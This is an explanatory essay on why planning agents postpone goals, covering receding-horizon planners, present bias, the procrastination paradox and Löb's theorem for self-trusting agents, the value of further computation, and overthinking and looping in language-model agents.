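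The planner has to know its deadline, however. One of the methods that Bansal and colleagues compared with LePlanner takes the number of remaining steps as an input, which in effect gives it a shrinking horizon. They count this as a disadvantage. A fixed deadline is also a problem if something unexpected blocks a robot until two steps before its deadline, because it may then have no way to finish in time. The designer has to decide whether the robot should give up or set a new deadline, but a robot that can always set a new deadline can again keep postponing its goal.

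#### Keeping the old plan

*An Optimization-Based Receding Horizon Trajectory Planning Algorithm* (Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that lets a planner replan without losing a working plan. The method was tested in simulation on a truck with a trailer. An ordinary route planner first finds a complete route to the destination, which may be clumsy. As the truck drives, a second planner improves the stretch just ahead. Each improved stretch must rejoin the old route, and the planner includes the rest of that route when it scores the options.

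The old route is always one of the options, so the total cost never rises. If every second of driving also has some minimum cost, the truck must arrive. Suppose the first route costs 120, each second costs at least 1, and the truck replans every half second. It can then replan at most 240 times. With a ten-second window, the truck arrives within 130 seconds, according to the bound from Bergman and colleagues. Once the rest of the route fits inside the window, the truck can stop replanning. They add that it could also keep replanning with a shrinking horizon, but would get the same route.

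Keeping the old plan unless a new one improves on it would break a tie like LePlanner's, because a plan that only arrives later is no better. This fails for Hutter's agent because each delay is an improvement. Requiring a minimum improvement, such as 0.01, solves this, since rewards never exceed 1 and the agent can therefore raise its planned reward at most 100 times. The same rule would not stop an agent from delaying at the button with reward t, where each delay adds a full unit.

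#### Weights that do not shift with the present

Hutter's explanation is that the agent's preferences change over time. With a two-cycle window, the agent gives full weight to rewards in the current and next cycles and none to later ones. At cycle 1 it therefore ignores the reward available at cycle 3, but at cycle 2 it counts that reward in full.

The table compares this with a constant discount factor and with present bias, in which everything after the present counts for a fixed fraction.

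| Weight on a reward | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | In 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present bias, with the future at half weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant discount factor of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Suppose an agent is comparing two rewards, one due in one step and the other in two. With a constant discount factor, their relative weight never changes. Under present bias, they start with equal weights, but when the earlier reward comes due, it has twice the weight of the later one. Hutter notes that any weights that depend only on the distance from the present can reverse an agent's preferences in this way, unless they shrink by a constant factor with each step.

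Weights can also stay consistent if they are tied to fixed dates. A fixed deadline, for example, gives full weight to cycles up to 10 and none to later ones, whatever the current cycle is. But consistency alone does not make an agent act, as Hutter's immortal agent shows. The discount factor of 0.95 works here because it also lowers the value of waiting. At cycle 5, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting one more cycle is worth only 0.79.

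Truncated planning can still work well in practice. Hutter points out that chess programs often look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the last position is. This estimate serves as a terminal cost, so its quality determines whether the program makes progress.

### Present bias

Economists usually explain human procrastination by a different kind of inconsistency. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 today. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The amount grows by 33 per cent in the first month but by an average of only about 1.6 per cent a month over the ten years, so no constant discount factor fits.

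A simple model by the economist George Akerlof multiplies any cost that falls today by a factor b greater than 1 and leaves later costs unchanged. Multiplying all later costs by β = 1/b instead gives the same choices.

In Akerlof's example, someone has to post a package. Suppose posting it takes effort worth 10, each day of delay costs 1, and b is 1.25. Posting it today feels like 12.5. Waiting until tomorrow feels like 1.25 for today's delay plus 10 for the posting, or 11.25. The sender waits, and faces the same comparison the next day. If the last possible day is day 30, the sender pays 29 for delay and 10 for posting, 39 in all, instead of 10. Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021), in *Present-Biased Optimization*, give the general condition for waiting as

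x + βc < c,

where x is the daily cost of delay and c is the cost of the task. Here β is 0.8, so the sender would post the package at once if each day of delay cost more than 2.

Like Hutter's agent, the sender always plans to wait once and then act. But waiting raises the reward for Hutter's agent, whereas it only makes the sender worse off. The sender would also agree that on any future day it would be better to post the package than to wait another day.

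#### How large the waste can grow

Kleinberg and Oren turned this into a general model of planning in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014). They draw a task as a network in which each node is a state of progress and each arrow is an action with a cost. At every node, the agent chooses the arrow that minimises

cost of this action + β × cheapest remaining cost from the next node.

The agent assumes it will take the lowest-cost route from the next node onwards, but when it gets there it applies the same biased rule again. The "cost ratio" is the total cost of the route the agent actually takes divided by the cost of the lowest-cost route. For the package it is 39/10, or 3.9, and it grows by 0.1 with each extra day.

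The ratio grows much faster if the task gets harder over time. Gravin and colleagues describe a student whose homework takes 1 unit of effort on the day of the lecture and twice as much each day after that, as the student forgets the lecture. With b = 3, doing it on the first day feels like 3 units and doing it the next day feels like 2, so the student waits. On the second day the figures are 6 and 4, and the student waits again. If this continues until the seventh day, and that is the last chance, the student spends 64 units of effort instead of 1.

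Kleinberg and Oren showed that if the cost ratio grows exponentially with the size of the network, then, possibly after merging some nodes, the network must contain a long chain of states that each have their own direct route to the goal. At each state, the agent can move along the chain instead of finishing. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) found the exact limit on the ratio, which is (1/β)ᵏ⁻² for a network that contains no such chain of k states. For k = 10, the limit is 256 if β = 0.5 but only about 6 if β = 0.8.

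An agent that is biased only on some days can still waste a lot. Suppose that each day the student's b is 3 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. The student has a better than even chance of finishing within two days. But the chance of still having the homework to do falls by a third each day while its cost doubles, so the expected cost grows with the deadline, from about 10 for seven days to about 8,400 for thirty. Gravin and colleagues proved that, for any random pattern of bias, the worst possible task is one where each day the agent can either finish at a growing cost or wait at no cost.

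Tasks that do not deteriorate are much safer. Gravin and colleagues show that the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of days if the cheapest remaining cost can never rise above its starting level. They give the example of marathon training, where missed sessions reduce fitness but not below where the runner began. If the remaining cost never rises at all and the agent is unbiased often enough, the ratio stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. In the package example, the remaining cost never rises, but the sender is biased every day, so the waste keeps growing.

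Fomin and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent collects a set of items, such as books that together cover a list of topics. An agent that always reads the easiest book first and underrates the effort of the others spends at most k times the least possible effort if it reads k books. If the agent collects rewards instead and underrates the later ones, it still gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total. If it overrates later rewards, it can do much worse, and its losses can grow exponentially with the value of what it collects.

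#### Giving up after preparing

Present bias can also make an agent prepare and then abandon the goal. Suppose a project needs a preparatory step that costs 1 and a final step that costs 4, and finishing brings a reward of 7. With β = 0.5, the agent initially weighs a cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 against a reward of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so it begins. After the preparation, the final step costs the full 4 but the reward still counts as 3.5, so the agent quits. It has lost 1 on a project that would have earned it a net 2 if finished.

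Taking away options can help an agent like this. If the courier collects packages only today and tomorrow, the sender's worst possible total is 11 instead of 39. But choosing which options to remove is hard in general. Tang and colleagues proved that finding a reduced network in which the agent reaches its goal is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding the smallest set of rewards along the way that would keep the agent going is also NP-hard.

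An agent can also protect itself by predicting its own bias. If the student with b = 3 knows that the bias will return every day, the student can reason backwards from the last chance on day 7. On day 6 the student would wait, because 3 × 32 is more than 64. On day 5 the student would do the homework, because waiting would delay it until day 7, and 3 × 16 is less than 64. The pattern alternates back to day 1, when doing the homework feels like 3 and waiting would mean doing it on day 3 for 4, so the student does it at once. With an eight-day deadline, the same reasoning leads the student to wait one day and do the homework for 2. The bias is as strong as before, but the student no longer assumes that they will do the work promptly later.

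## Agents that trust a successor to finish the task

An agent can also postpone forever because it seems to have proved that another agent will act. Suppose an endless line of agents, one for each step, share the goal that at least one of them presses a button. They don't care when this happens, but each slightly prefers that another agent do it. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

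The rule sounds responsible, since it doesn't let an agent wait on a hunch. But an agent that follows it can reason as follows:

1. The next agent follows my rule. It will either press or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that some agent after it will press.
2. If it presses, we have achieved the goal.
3. If it waits, it has a proof that a later agent will press. I trust its proofs, so a later agent will press.
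4. Either way, some agent after me will press.
5. I have now proved what the rule requires, so I wait.

Every agent in the line can reason this way, so every agent waits. Each has proved that someone will press, and nobody does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox in a 2013 technical note. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrate it with a single program that can press the button or leave itself unchanged for the next step. The program waits because it can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, even though it has no preference for leaving the job to its later self.

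Each agent leaves the task to its successor without preparing anything, so the successor is no better able to finish it. The trouble comes from the words "I trust its proofs" in line 3.

### What it takes to trust a proof

A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is the standard example. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves about the ordinary whole numbers is true.

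Consistency is weaker than soundness, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent". Adding that statement to PA as an axiom therefore gives a consistent theory with a false axiom. Likewise, a consistent theory can prove that someone will press the button when nobody ever will.

Line 3 needs soundness, which means the agent has to accept, for any statement X, that if its successor's theory proves X, then X is true. If both agents use the same theory, that theory has to prove its own soundness. When X is "0 = 1", it has to prove "if this theory proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to proving that the theory never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory at least as strong as PA can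 prove its own consistency. So a theory of that strength that proves its own soundness is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the point to individual statements. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if a theory proves "if X is provable, then X", it proves X. An agent can therefore show that its own theory's proofs of X are reliable only if it can already prove X. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if the theory proves L, then X."

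- Suppose the theory proves L. Then it also proves that it proves L, and from these two theorems it derives X.
- By assumption, if the theory proves X, then X is true. So if the theory proves L, then X is true.
- That is what L states, and the theory can carry out this whole argument itself. It therefore proves L.
- Since it proves L, it also proves X.

The argument requires little more than a reasoner that can combine its own theorems and recognise what it has proved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use as foundations, make the same assumptions and become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

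In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the program presses the button by default. A second component, which the program does not fully trust, can suggest another action, but the program accepts it only with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. To justify waiting, the program must prove that its later self will do at least as well as it would by pressing now. That later self will either press or act on a proof, so the program needs to trust proofs in its own theory. If it has an axiom that grants this trust, it waits forever. By Löb's theorem, the axiom also lets it prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default.

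Suppose instead that the program uses ZFC, the set theory on which most mathematics rests. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove its own soundness, so the program cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. But for the same reason, it cannot approve an improved version of itself that also uses ZFC, even when the change is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

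The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, carrying on might by luck lead the machine to "prove" and adopt the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite would be strictly better.

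### When each theory vouches for the next

Gödel's theorem stops a theory from proving itself sound, but it doesn't obviously stop one theory from proving another sound. So one might give each agent its own theory, with each theory proving that the next one is sound. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that an endless series of such theories fails too, and Yudkowsky's note presents their theorem. If the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on are all at least as strong as PA, and each proves "if the next theory proves X, then X" for every statement X, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

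A model of a theory is a collection of objects that satisfies its axioms. The standard model of PA contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, while nonstandard models contain extra "numbers" as well. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* gives the example of three extra numbers that form a loop, each following the one before. PA's induction axioms exclude such loops, but they cannot exclude extra numbers that are larger than every number one could reach by counting up from 0.

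The button example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose agent *n* reasons in Tₙ and waits if Tₙ proves that a later agent presses the button. Tₙ can reproduce lines 1 to 4 above, using its trust in the next theory for line 3, so it proves that some agent after *n* presses the button. This is true of every *n*, so all the agents wait.

PA can check each of these proofs, so it proves that agent 0 waits, that agent 1 waits, and so on for each specific agent. Each Tₙ proves that some agent presses the button, but because it includes PA, it also proves of each specific agent that it doesn't. No finite set of these theorems is contradictory, so Tₙ may well be consistent. But in any model of Tₙ, the agent that presses must have a number larger than all the ordinary ones, so no amount of waiting ever reaches its step.

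The argument assumes that a single program can list all the theories, because the agents' rule has to refer to all of them. A machine that uses the theories would need such a list anyway.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in a logic that assigns probabilities to statements instead of relying on proof alone. Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed this logic partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

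Reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic, give a simpler example. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer either way, which lets it avoid contradicting itself.

Let aₙ be the probability that agent *n* presses, and bₙ the probability, according to the oracle, that agent *n* or a later one does. Agent *n* must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the agent may do either. The probabilities also have to satisfy

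bₙ = 1 − (1 − aₙ)(1 − bₙ₊₁).

Suppose some bₙ were below 1. Then bₙ₊₁ would also be below 1, since it leaves out agent *n*'s own chance of pressing. Agent *n* would therefore have to press, making bₙ equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So every bₙ must be 1. But if bₙ₊₁ is 1, the equation holds for any aₙ, including 0, so the oracle can consistently report that someone is certain to press while every agent waits.

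The oracle could just as consistently report the same thing while every agent presses, or while every agent tosses a coin. The rules don't exclude the case in which no agent presses. The equation V = max(1, V) at the full kiln has the same fault, since a wrong value of V can satisfy it by appearing on both sides. A program that checked the agents one by one for a press would never stop if there was none. Each program here queries the oracle instead, which ensures that it gets an answer, but that answer no longer depends on anyone pressing.

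### Limiting the trust

The simplest logical repair lets an agent trust only successors that use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, and so on up to T₇. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. At the button these agents wait at most seven times, because the agent with T₀ can't justify waiting and presses. But this argument also lets them approve only seven rewrites. A designer can choose a larger number, but only at the start. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this repair particularly satisfactory.

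They find more promise in a 2013 result of Fallenstein's, which gives an infinite series of sound theories. Each theory trusts the next, but only about statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computation can check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if the environment is computable, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not. This is the distinction between "always" and "eventually" in temporal logic. An agent using these theories can approve any number of successors on safety grounds, but it cannot complete line 3 in the button problem.

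Discounting lets agents pursue some goals that would otherwise be ruled out, because it limits how much late rewards can add to the total. Fallenstein and Soares use this limit to restate "this action has at least as high a total reward" as a claim about finite stretches of time, which the theories can handle.

Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, gives agents goals that cover only the next κ steps, where κ is a number whose value they never learn. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that this does not make the chain of agents finite, because no agent ever learns anything about κ and so none can find that it has run out. Each agent thinks its successors might be inconsistent after κ steps, but this doesn't matter to it, since it has no goals for what happens after that. If the goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps, an agent that cannot rule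 out that κ is 0 has no proof that the goal will be met if it waits.

A more radical option is to replace provability with something weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of "assertible" statements to a theory. The enlarged theory can affirm that everything it proves is assertible, which is a kind of endorsement of its own reasoning. However, starting from a consistent theory isn't enough to make this endorsement reliable. If the starting theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. An agent deciding whether to press the button also needs to know more than that the claim "someone will press it" is assertible.

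*Tiling Agents* is a post about agents that use a logic in which contradictions do not imply everything. Its comments raise the central question of when an agent's proof that its action achieves the goal means that the action really does. One commenter suggested that agents act on a proof only if they can't also prove the opposite, but suspected that this would bring the old difficulties back. The check would not help in the endless series of theories, at least, because if those theories are consistent, they prove that someone presses the button and never prove that nobody does.

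### A last agent, a fading stake and a fallible successor

Other replies leave the logic alone and change the situation the agents face.

One of these starts from the observation that the reasoning has no base case. Each agent's claim that someone will press depends on a later agent's claim, and so on without end, so nothing supports the chain as a whole. If there is a last agent, it has no one to pass the job to and must press, so the earlier agents are right to rely on it. A finite universe would provide a last agent. Designers could also order the agents in a way that permits no endless chain of successors. *Self-referential theories* (2020), which studies families of true theories that describe one another, uses orderings of this kind.

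This diagnosis is right, but it leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Research on trust between agents was meant to let a system improve itself any number of times without knowing the number in advance. Having a last agent also does not guarantee prompt action, because in a line of a million agents, the first 999,999 can all correctly prove that they may wait.

Fallenstein suggested instead that very late actions should have little effect on utility. With a discount factor of 0.99, a press *n* steps from now is worth at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 0.01 after 459 steps. If everyone waits, the value at each step must be 0.99 times the value at the next, so today's value is at most 0.99ⁿ for every *n* and must therefore be 0. The oracle's false answer no longer supports itself, and the agent has a reason to press.

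The condition rules out some goals that aren't obviously foolish. For example, a person might think that no finite time *t* is long enough for a wonderful civilisation that lasts until *t* and then dies to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

A third suggestion relies on imperfect successors. An agent that chooses partly at random always has some chance of failing to press, which could give its predecessor a reason not to leave the job to it. This reason holds only if there is some chance that every later agent will fail. If each one presses with probability 0.9, independently of the others, someone is still certain to press eventually, and the predecessor loses nothing by waiting.

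Suppose the line has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step, the press is worth 1 to every agent, and the agent that presses loses 0.05. Pressing now is then worth 0.95 to that agent. Leaving it to an agent five steps away is worth slightly more, 0.99⁵ or about 0.951, but leaving it to one six steps away is worth only 0.941. An agent will therefore wait only if another agent will press within the next five steps, so the delay stays short.

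This works only while the danger lasts. Suppose the line's risk of breaking shrinks at each step (1 in 4, then 1 in 9, and so on), as it did for the agent whose preparations made it safer. By step 20, the chance that the line will ever break is below 5 per cent. Because the agents have become dependable, each one from then on would rather leave the press to some later agent, however distant, than accept a loss of 0.05 by pressing now, and the paradox returns in full.

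### Whether finite agents meet the problem

Some people familiar with this work find the paradox hard to take seriously because no real machine will run forever. Many methods of reasoning break down on infinite decision problems, so another failure may not seem alarming. The usual argument for taking the paradox seriously is that a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal account without this insight lacks part of what makes human reasoning reliable.

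The paradox can arise even for an agent that won't run forever, as long as it reasons as if its line of successors had no end. The first agent in the line already proves something false. Suppose an operator switches a machine off after 1,000 steps, but the machine's model of the world doesn't include that possibility. The machine can reason its way to waiting at all 1,000 steps. If its model does include the shutdown, or even the risk of one, the machine has a reason to press the button, because there may be no successor to press it later.

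A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited computing power. Critch proved it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it. The theorem concerns a statement that depends on a number *k*. If a system can show that, for every large *k*, a proof of the statement within the limit *k* would make the statement true, then such a proof exists for every *k* above some threshold.

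Löb's theorem can lead to good outcomes. Imagine a program that cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When it plays against a copy of itself, a proof of cooperation would make both programs cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that the proof exists, and they do cooperate. In the button problem, however, a proof that someone else will press the button makes an agent wait, and if every agent waits for this reason, the button is never pressed.

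Agents in finite groups can delay for different reasons. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study "labour games", in which agents must together perform an action a set number of times before a deadline. Each agent wants the task finished while doing as little of the work as possible. They find that an agent that cannot see into the others tends to put off its share. This delay doesn't depend on any agent proving something false, and the deadline keeps it from lasting forever. But an agent that leaves its work to the end has no time to make up the shortfall if another agent fails to do its share.

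It is less clear how far results about proofs apply to systems that don't use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Soares did this work, answered a similar criticism in a document from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. MIRI replied that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system would probably use some kind of formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a successor's code. Their better evidence is that the paradox recurs in Christiano's probabilistic logic. However, that logic is also highly idealised, and neither argument includes an example of a working system that stalled in this way.

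### Trust between successive agents since 2025

Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoners that use probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them later.

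In updateless decision theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. Such an agent should also handle the button, because one of the policies it compares is "always wait", under which nobody presses it.

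Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because a single decision settles everything and no agent really has to trust another. The result also conflicts with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, knew that it would try to win but could not have worked out its moves themselves.

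In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too. To prove that this version tiles, Demski and colleagues first have to assume that such problems don't arise. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for weaker ones. They present all their results as preliminary sketches.

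Even a complete proof of tiling would not guarantee that any agent presses the button. In the endless line, each agent is convinced that some agent will press it, so none wants to modify its successor. By this definition they trust each other perfectly, but a guarantee would also have to show that their trust is justified.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automated check can supply that justification. Their "gate" is a program that must always either accept or reject a proposed new version of an agent. They show that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, one can write a candidate that computes the gate's decision about that candidate, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result still holds if the gate decides partly at random and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of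 the time. They acknowledge that the basic result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs.

Guarantees are possible again if the gate only has to evaluate a limited number of candidates on a limited test, but they cover only the score on that test. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every new version scores higher on the test and does worse at the real goal. In the button example, a test that runs a successor for 1,000 steps can't distinguish one that would press the button at step 1,001 from one that would never press it.

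*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also does without exact proof. Citing the Löbian obstacle, it requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon T. In the button example, this is enough to get the button pressed if T ends at a fixed step. But if T restarts with each successor, the horizon keeps moving and every agent can leave the press to the next.

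## Endless deliberation and subgoals pursued for their own sake

An agent can also prepare forever because it assigns the wrong value to preparation. If thinking carries no penalty, the agent always has a reason to think a little longer before acting. If a subgoal has its own reward, achieving it repeatedly may earn more reward than reaching the goal. Either failure can happen even when the goal has a fixed value and the agent has no successor to leave the goal to.

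### What another thought is worth

Thinking is a preparatory action, since it matters to the agent only if it leads to a better choice. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this idea to define the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises this value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for computing. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

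Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, analyse a small problem, which we can restate using a kiln. An agent must choose one of two clays for a single brick. Clay A produces a sound brick half the time. Clay B's success rate is either one third or two thirds, and the agent considers both equally likely. It can simulate firing clay B as often as it likes before it chooses.

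Without any simulation, each clay offers a 0.5 chance of a sound brick. One simulated success raises the estimate for clay B to 5/9. One failure lowers it to 4/9, and the agent would then use clay A. After a single simulation it can therefore expect

1/2 × 5/9 + 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.528.

The simulation improves the choice by about 0.028, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

A penalty for each thought also limits how long an optimal agent will think. Suppose thinking can add at most 1 to the agent's reward, and each thought subtracts *c*. If the agent expects to think *N* times, its expected gain over acting at once is at most 1 − *cN*. This is negative when *N* is above 1/*c*, so an optimal agent expects to think at most 1/*c* times, or 200 times if *c* is 0.005.

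Hay and colleagues prove a tighter limit by replacing the 1 with the value of perfect information, which is the agent's average gain from knowing in advance how good each option is. In the clay example, knowing clay B's true success rate would help only if clay B is the better one. That happens half the time and adds 1/6, so the average gain is 1/12. If each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's utility, the same argument limits the expected number of simulations to about 17. Under the best rule, the agent simulates until successes and failures differ by two, which takes only 3.6 simulations on average.

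If the agent loses nothing by thinking, the limit disappears, because further simulations could still change its choice of clay, however strongly the evidence favours one.

These limits apply to averages, and a single run can exceed them. If successes and failures are equal after 18 simulations, the agent has spent 0.09, more than perfect information was worth. This happens in about 7 runs in 10,000. The agent should still continue, because it knows as much about clay B as it did at the start and cannot recover what it has spent. Hay and colleagues use the example to refute the natural idea that an optimal agent never spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. They also write that an optimal agent can compute forever, although their own theorem shows that the probability of this is zero.

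Some problems do limit how many simulations are worth running. If one option succeeds with a known probability λ and the agent initially considers every success rate for the other equally likely, the best policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations. With λ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.005, that is 47. Each new result shifts the estimate less than the one before, until no further result could shift it enough to justify another simulation. In the clay example, by contrast, only the lead matters, so the agent can return to where it began.

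#### Where the price can go wrong

A common shortcut is to ask only whether thinking once more and then acting beats acting now. The agent in the opening case made the same kind of comparison and never acted, but its trips carried no penalty and its gains had no limit. When thinking carries a penalty, the shortcut can instead make an agent act too soon. Suppose clay A succeeds 57 per cent of the time and each simulation carries a penalty of 0.001. One simulated success would raise clay B only to 0.556, so a single simulation can't change the choice and the shortcut gives it no value. Two successes in a row would raise clay B to 0.6. They occur 28 per cent of the time, which makes the pair of simulations worth about 0.008, well above their combined penalty. Hay and colleagues show that whenever the shortcut recommends more thinking, the optimal policy does too, so the shortcut never makes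 an agent think for too long.

If thinking takes time, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of acting by about 1 per cent for each step of thought. But many planners use a model in which time passes only when the agent acts, so they apply no penalty for thinking, however heavily they discount later rewards. A method that Go programs used to guide their search also lacks this penalty. Its designers borrowed it from the theory of repeated gambles, which assumes an endless series of trials, so the method has no rule for stopping.

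Working out how long to think also takes thought. For the problem with the firm cap, the time needed to compute the best policy grows with 1/*c*², so reducing the penalty for each thought to a tenth makes the calculation take about a hundred times longer. Hay and colleagues consider this calculation suitable mainly when each simulation uses a lot of resources or the decision is critical, and develop quicker approximations for other cases.

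### A robot that plans without moving

In *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a robot in a small grid keeps planning and never takes a step, which Howard calls "paralysis". The robot can set off in two directions that its planner scores almost equally, and starting to move carries a small penalty. Each time the robot replans, waiting one more tick scores slightly better than setting off.

This happens only if the planner underestimates the cost of waiting, because the robot will incur the starting cost whenever it leaves. Suppose the trip costs 10, starting costs 0.2 and each tick of waiting costs 0.1. Leaving now costs 10.2 and leaving at the next tick costs 10.3, so the robot should leave now. But if the planner counts the starting cost only when the robot starts on the current tick, waiting appears to cost 10.1. The same error recurs at every tick, so the robot keeps waiting. The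 sender who put off posting a package made a similar mistake by giving extra weight to today's effort.

Howard proposes several remedies:

- After a set number of ticks without movement, the robot takes the best safe first step and commits to the next few.
- The robot may stay idle only if every available step looks worse than idling by more than a fixed margin.
- Idling incurs a "tax" that grows while the robot stands still and resets when it moves. In the example, a tax that rises by 0.02 a tick gets the robot moving once it has risen six times.

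Forcing a step would be a mistake if the robot were still learning something useful by waiting, so Howard's test for paralysis requires that no new observations are coming in. A predicted hazard also overrides the commitment to move.

Howard also describes "optimality compulsion", in which a planner keeps replacing a workable route with one that is less than 1 per cent better. The proposed cure is to switch only if the new route saves enough to make up for the switch, plus a margin of, say, 1 or 2 per cent of the whole journey. Howard made up these cases to illustrate the failures, so they show how a planner can stall but not how often robots do.

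### Language-model agents that deliberate or repeat themselves

Studies have measured this problem in language-model agents. In these agents, a program repeatedly asks a language model for the next action, carries it out with a tool, and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model usually has no explicit estimate of how useful another step of reasoning or observation would be.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that an agent has to find and repair. They used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score each run from 0 to 10 for how far the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from its environment. Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. The paper also calls the difference nearly threefold, which these averages don't support.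 In both groups, models with higher scores repaired fewer faults.

The score combines three patterns: "analysis paralysis", where an agent makes elaborate plans but carries out few of them; issuing several actions at once without waiting for results; and giving up early because the agent has predicted the outcome. An agent that acts rashly can therefore score as high as one that never acts.

An agent that thinks for longer does not necessarily get a higher overthinking score. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly lower at high reasoning effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77). It solved 29.1 per cent of the problems for $1,400 at high effort and 21.0 per cent for $400 at low effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran the low-effort version twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower score, it solved 27.3 per cent for $800. Both runs faced the same problem, so difficulty cannot explain why the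 lower-scoring run was more often right. But an agent may also start to overthink because its attempt is already failing, so the result doesn't establish that overthinking causes the failure.

#### Repeating a step that has nothing more to give

Repeated actions are easier to count than overthinking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives figures for two unnamed models. One made the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in a row in 12.4 per cent of samples, and the other in 28.9 per cent. The second model also restated a plan without learning from feedback in 55.3 per cent of samples, compared with 3.6 per cent for the first.

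*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns an observation the agent already has. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and finds one. It should then mark that server as visited, but it runs the same search twice more and gets the same answer. A search that returns nothing new cannot improve any decision, so its value is negative if it uses any time or compute.

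In tests on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks when it could read its full history. Long histories don't fit into a model's input, so agents often replace the older parts with a summary. With summaries, the loop rate rose to 57.3 per cent.

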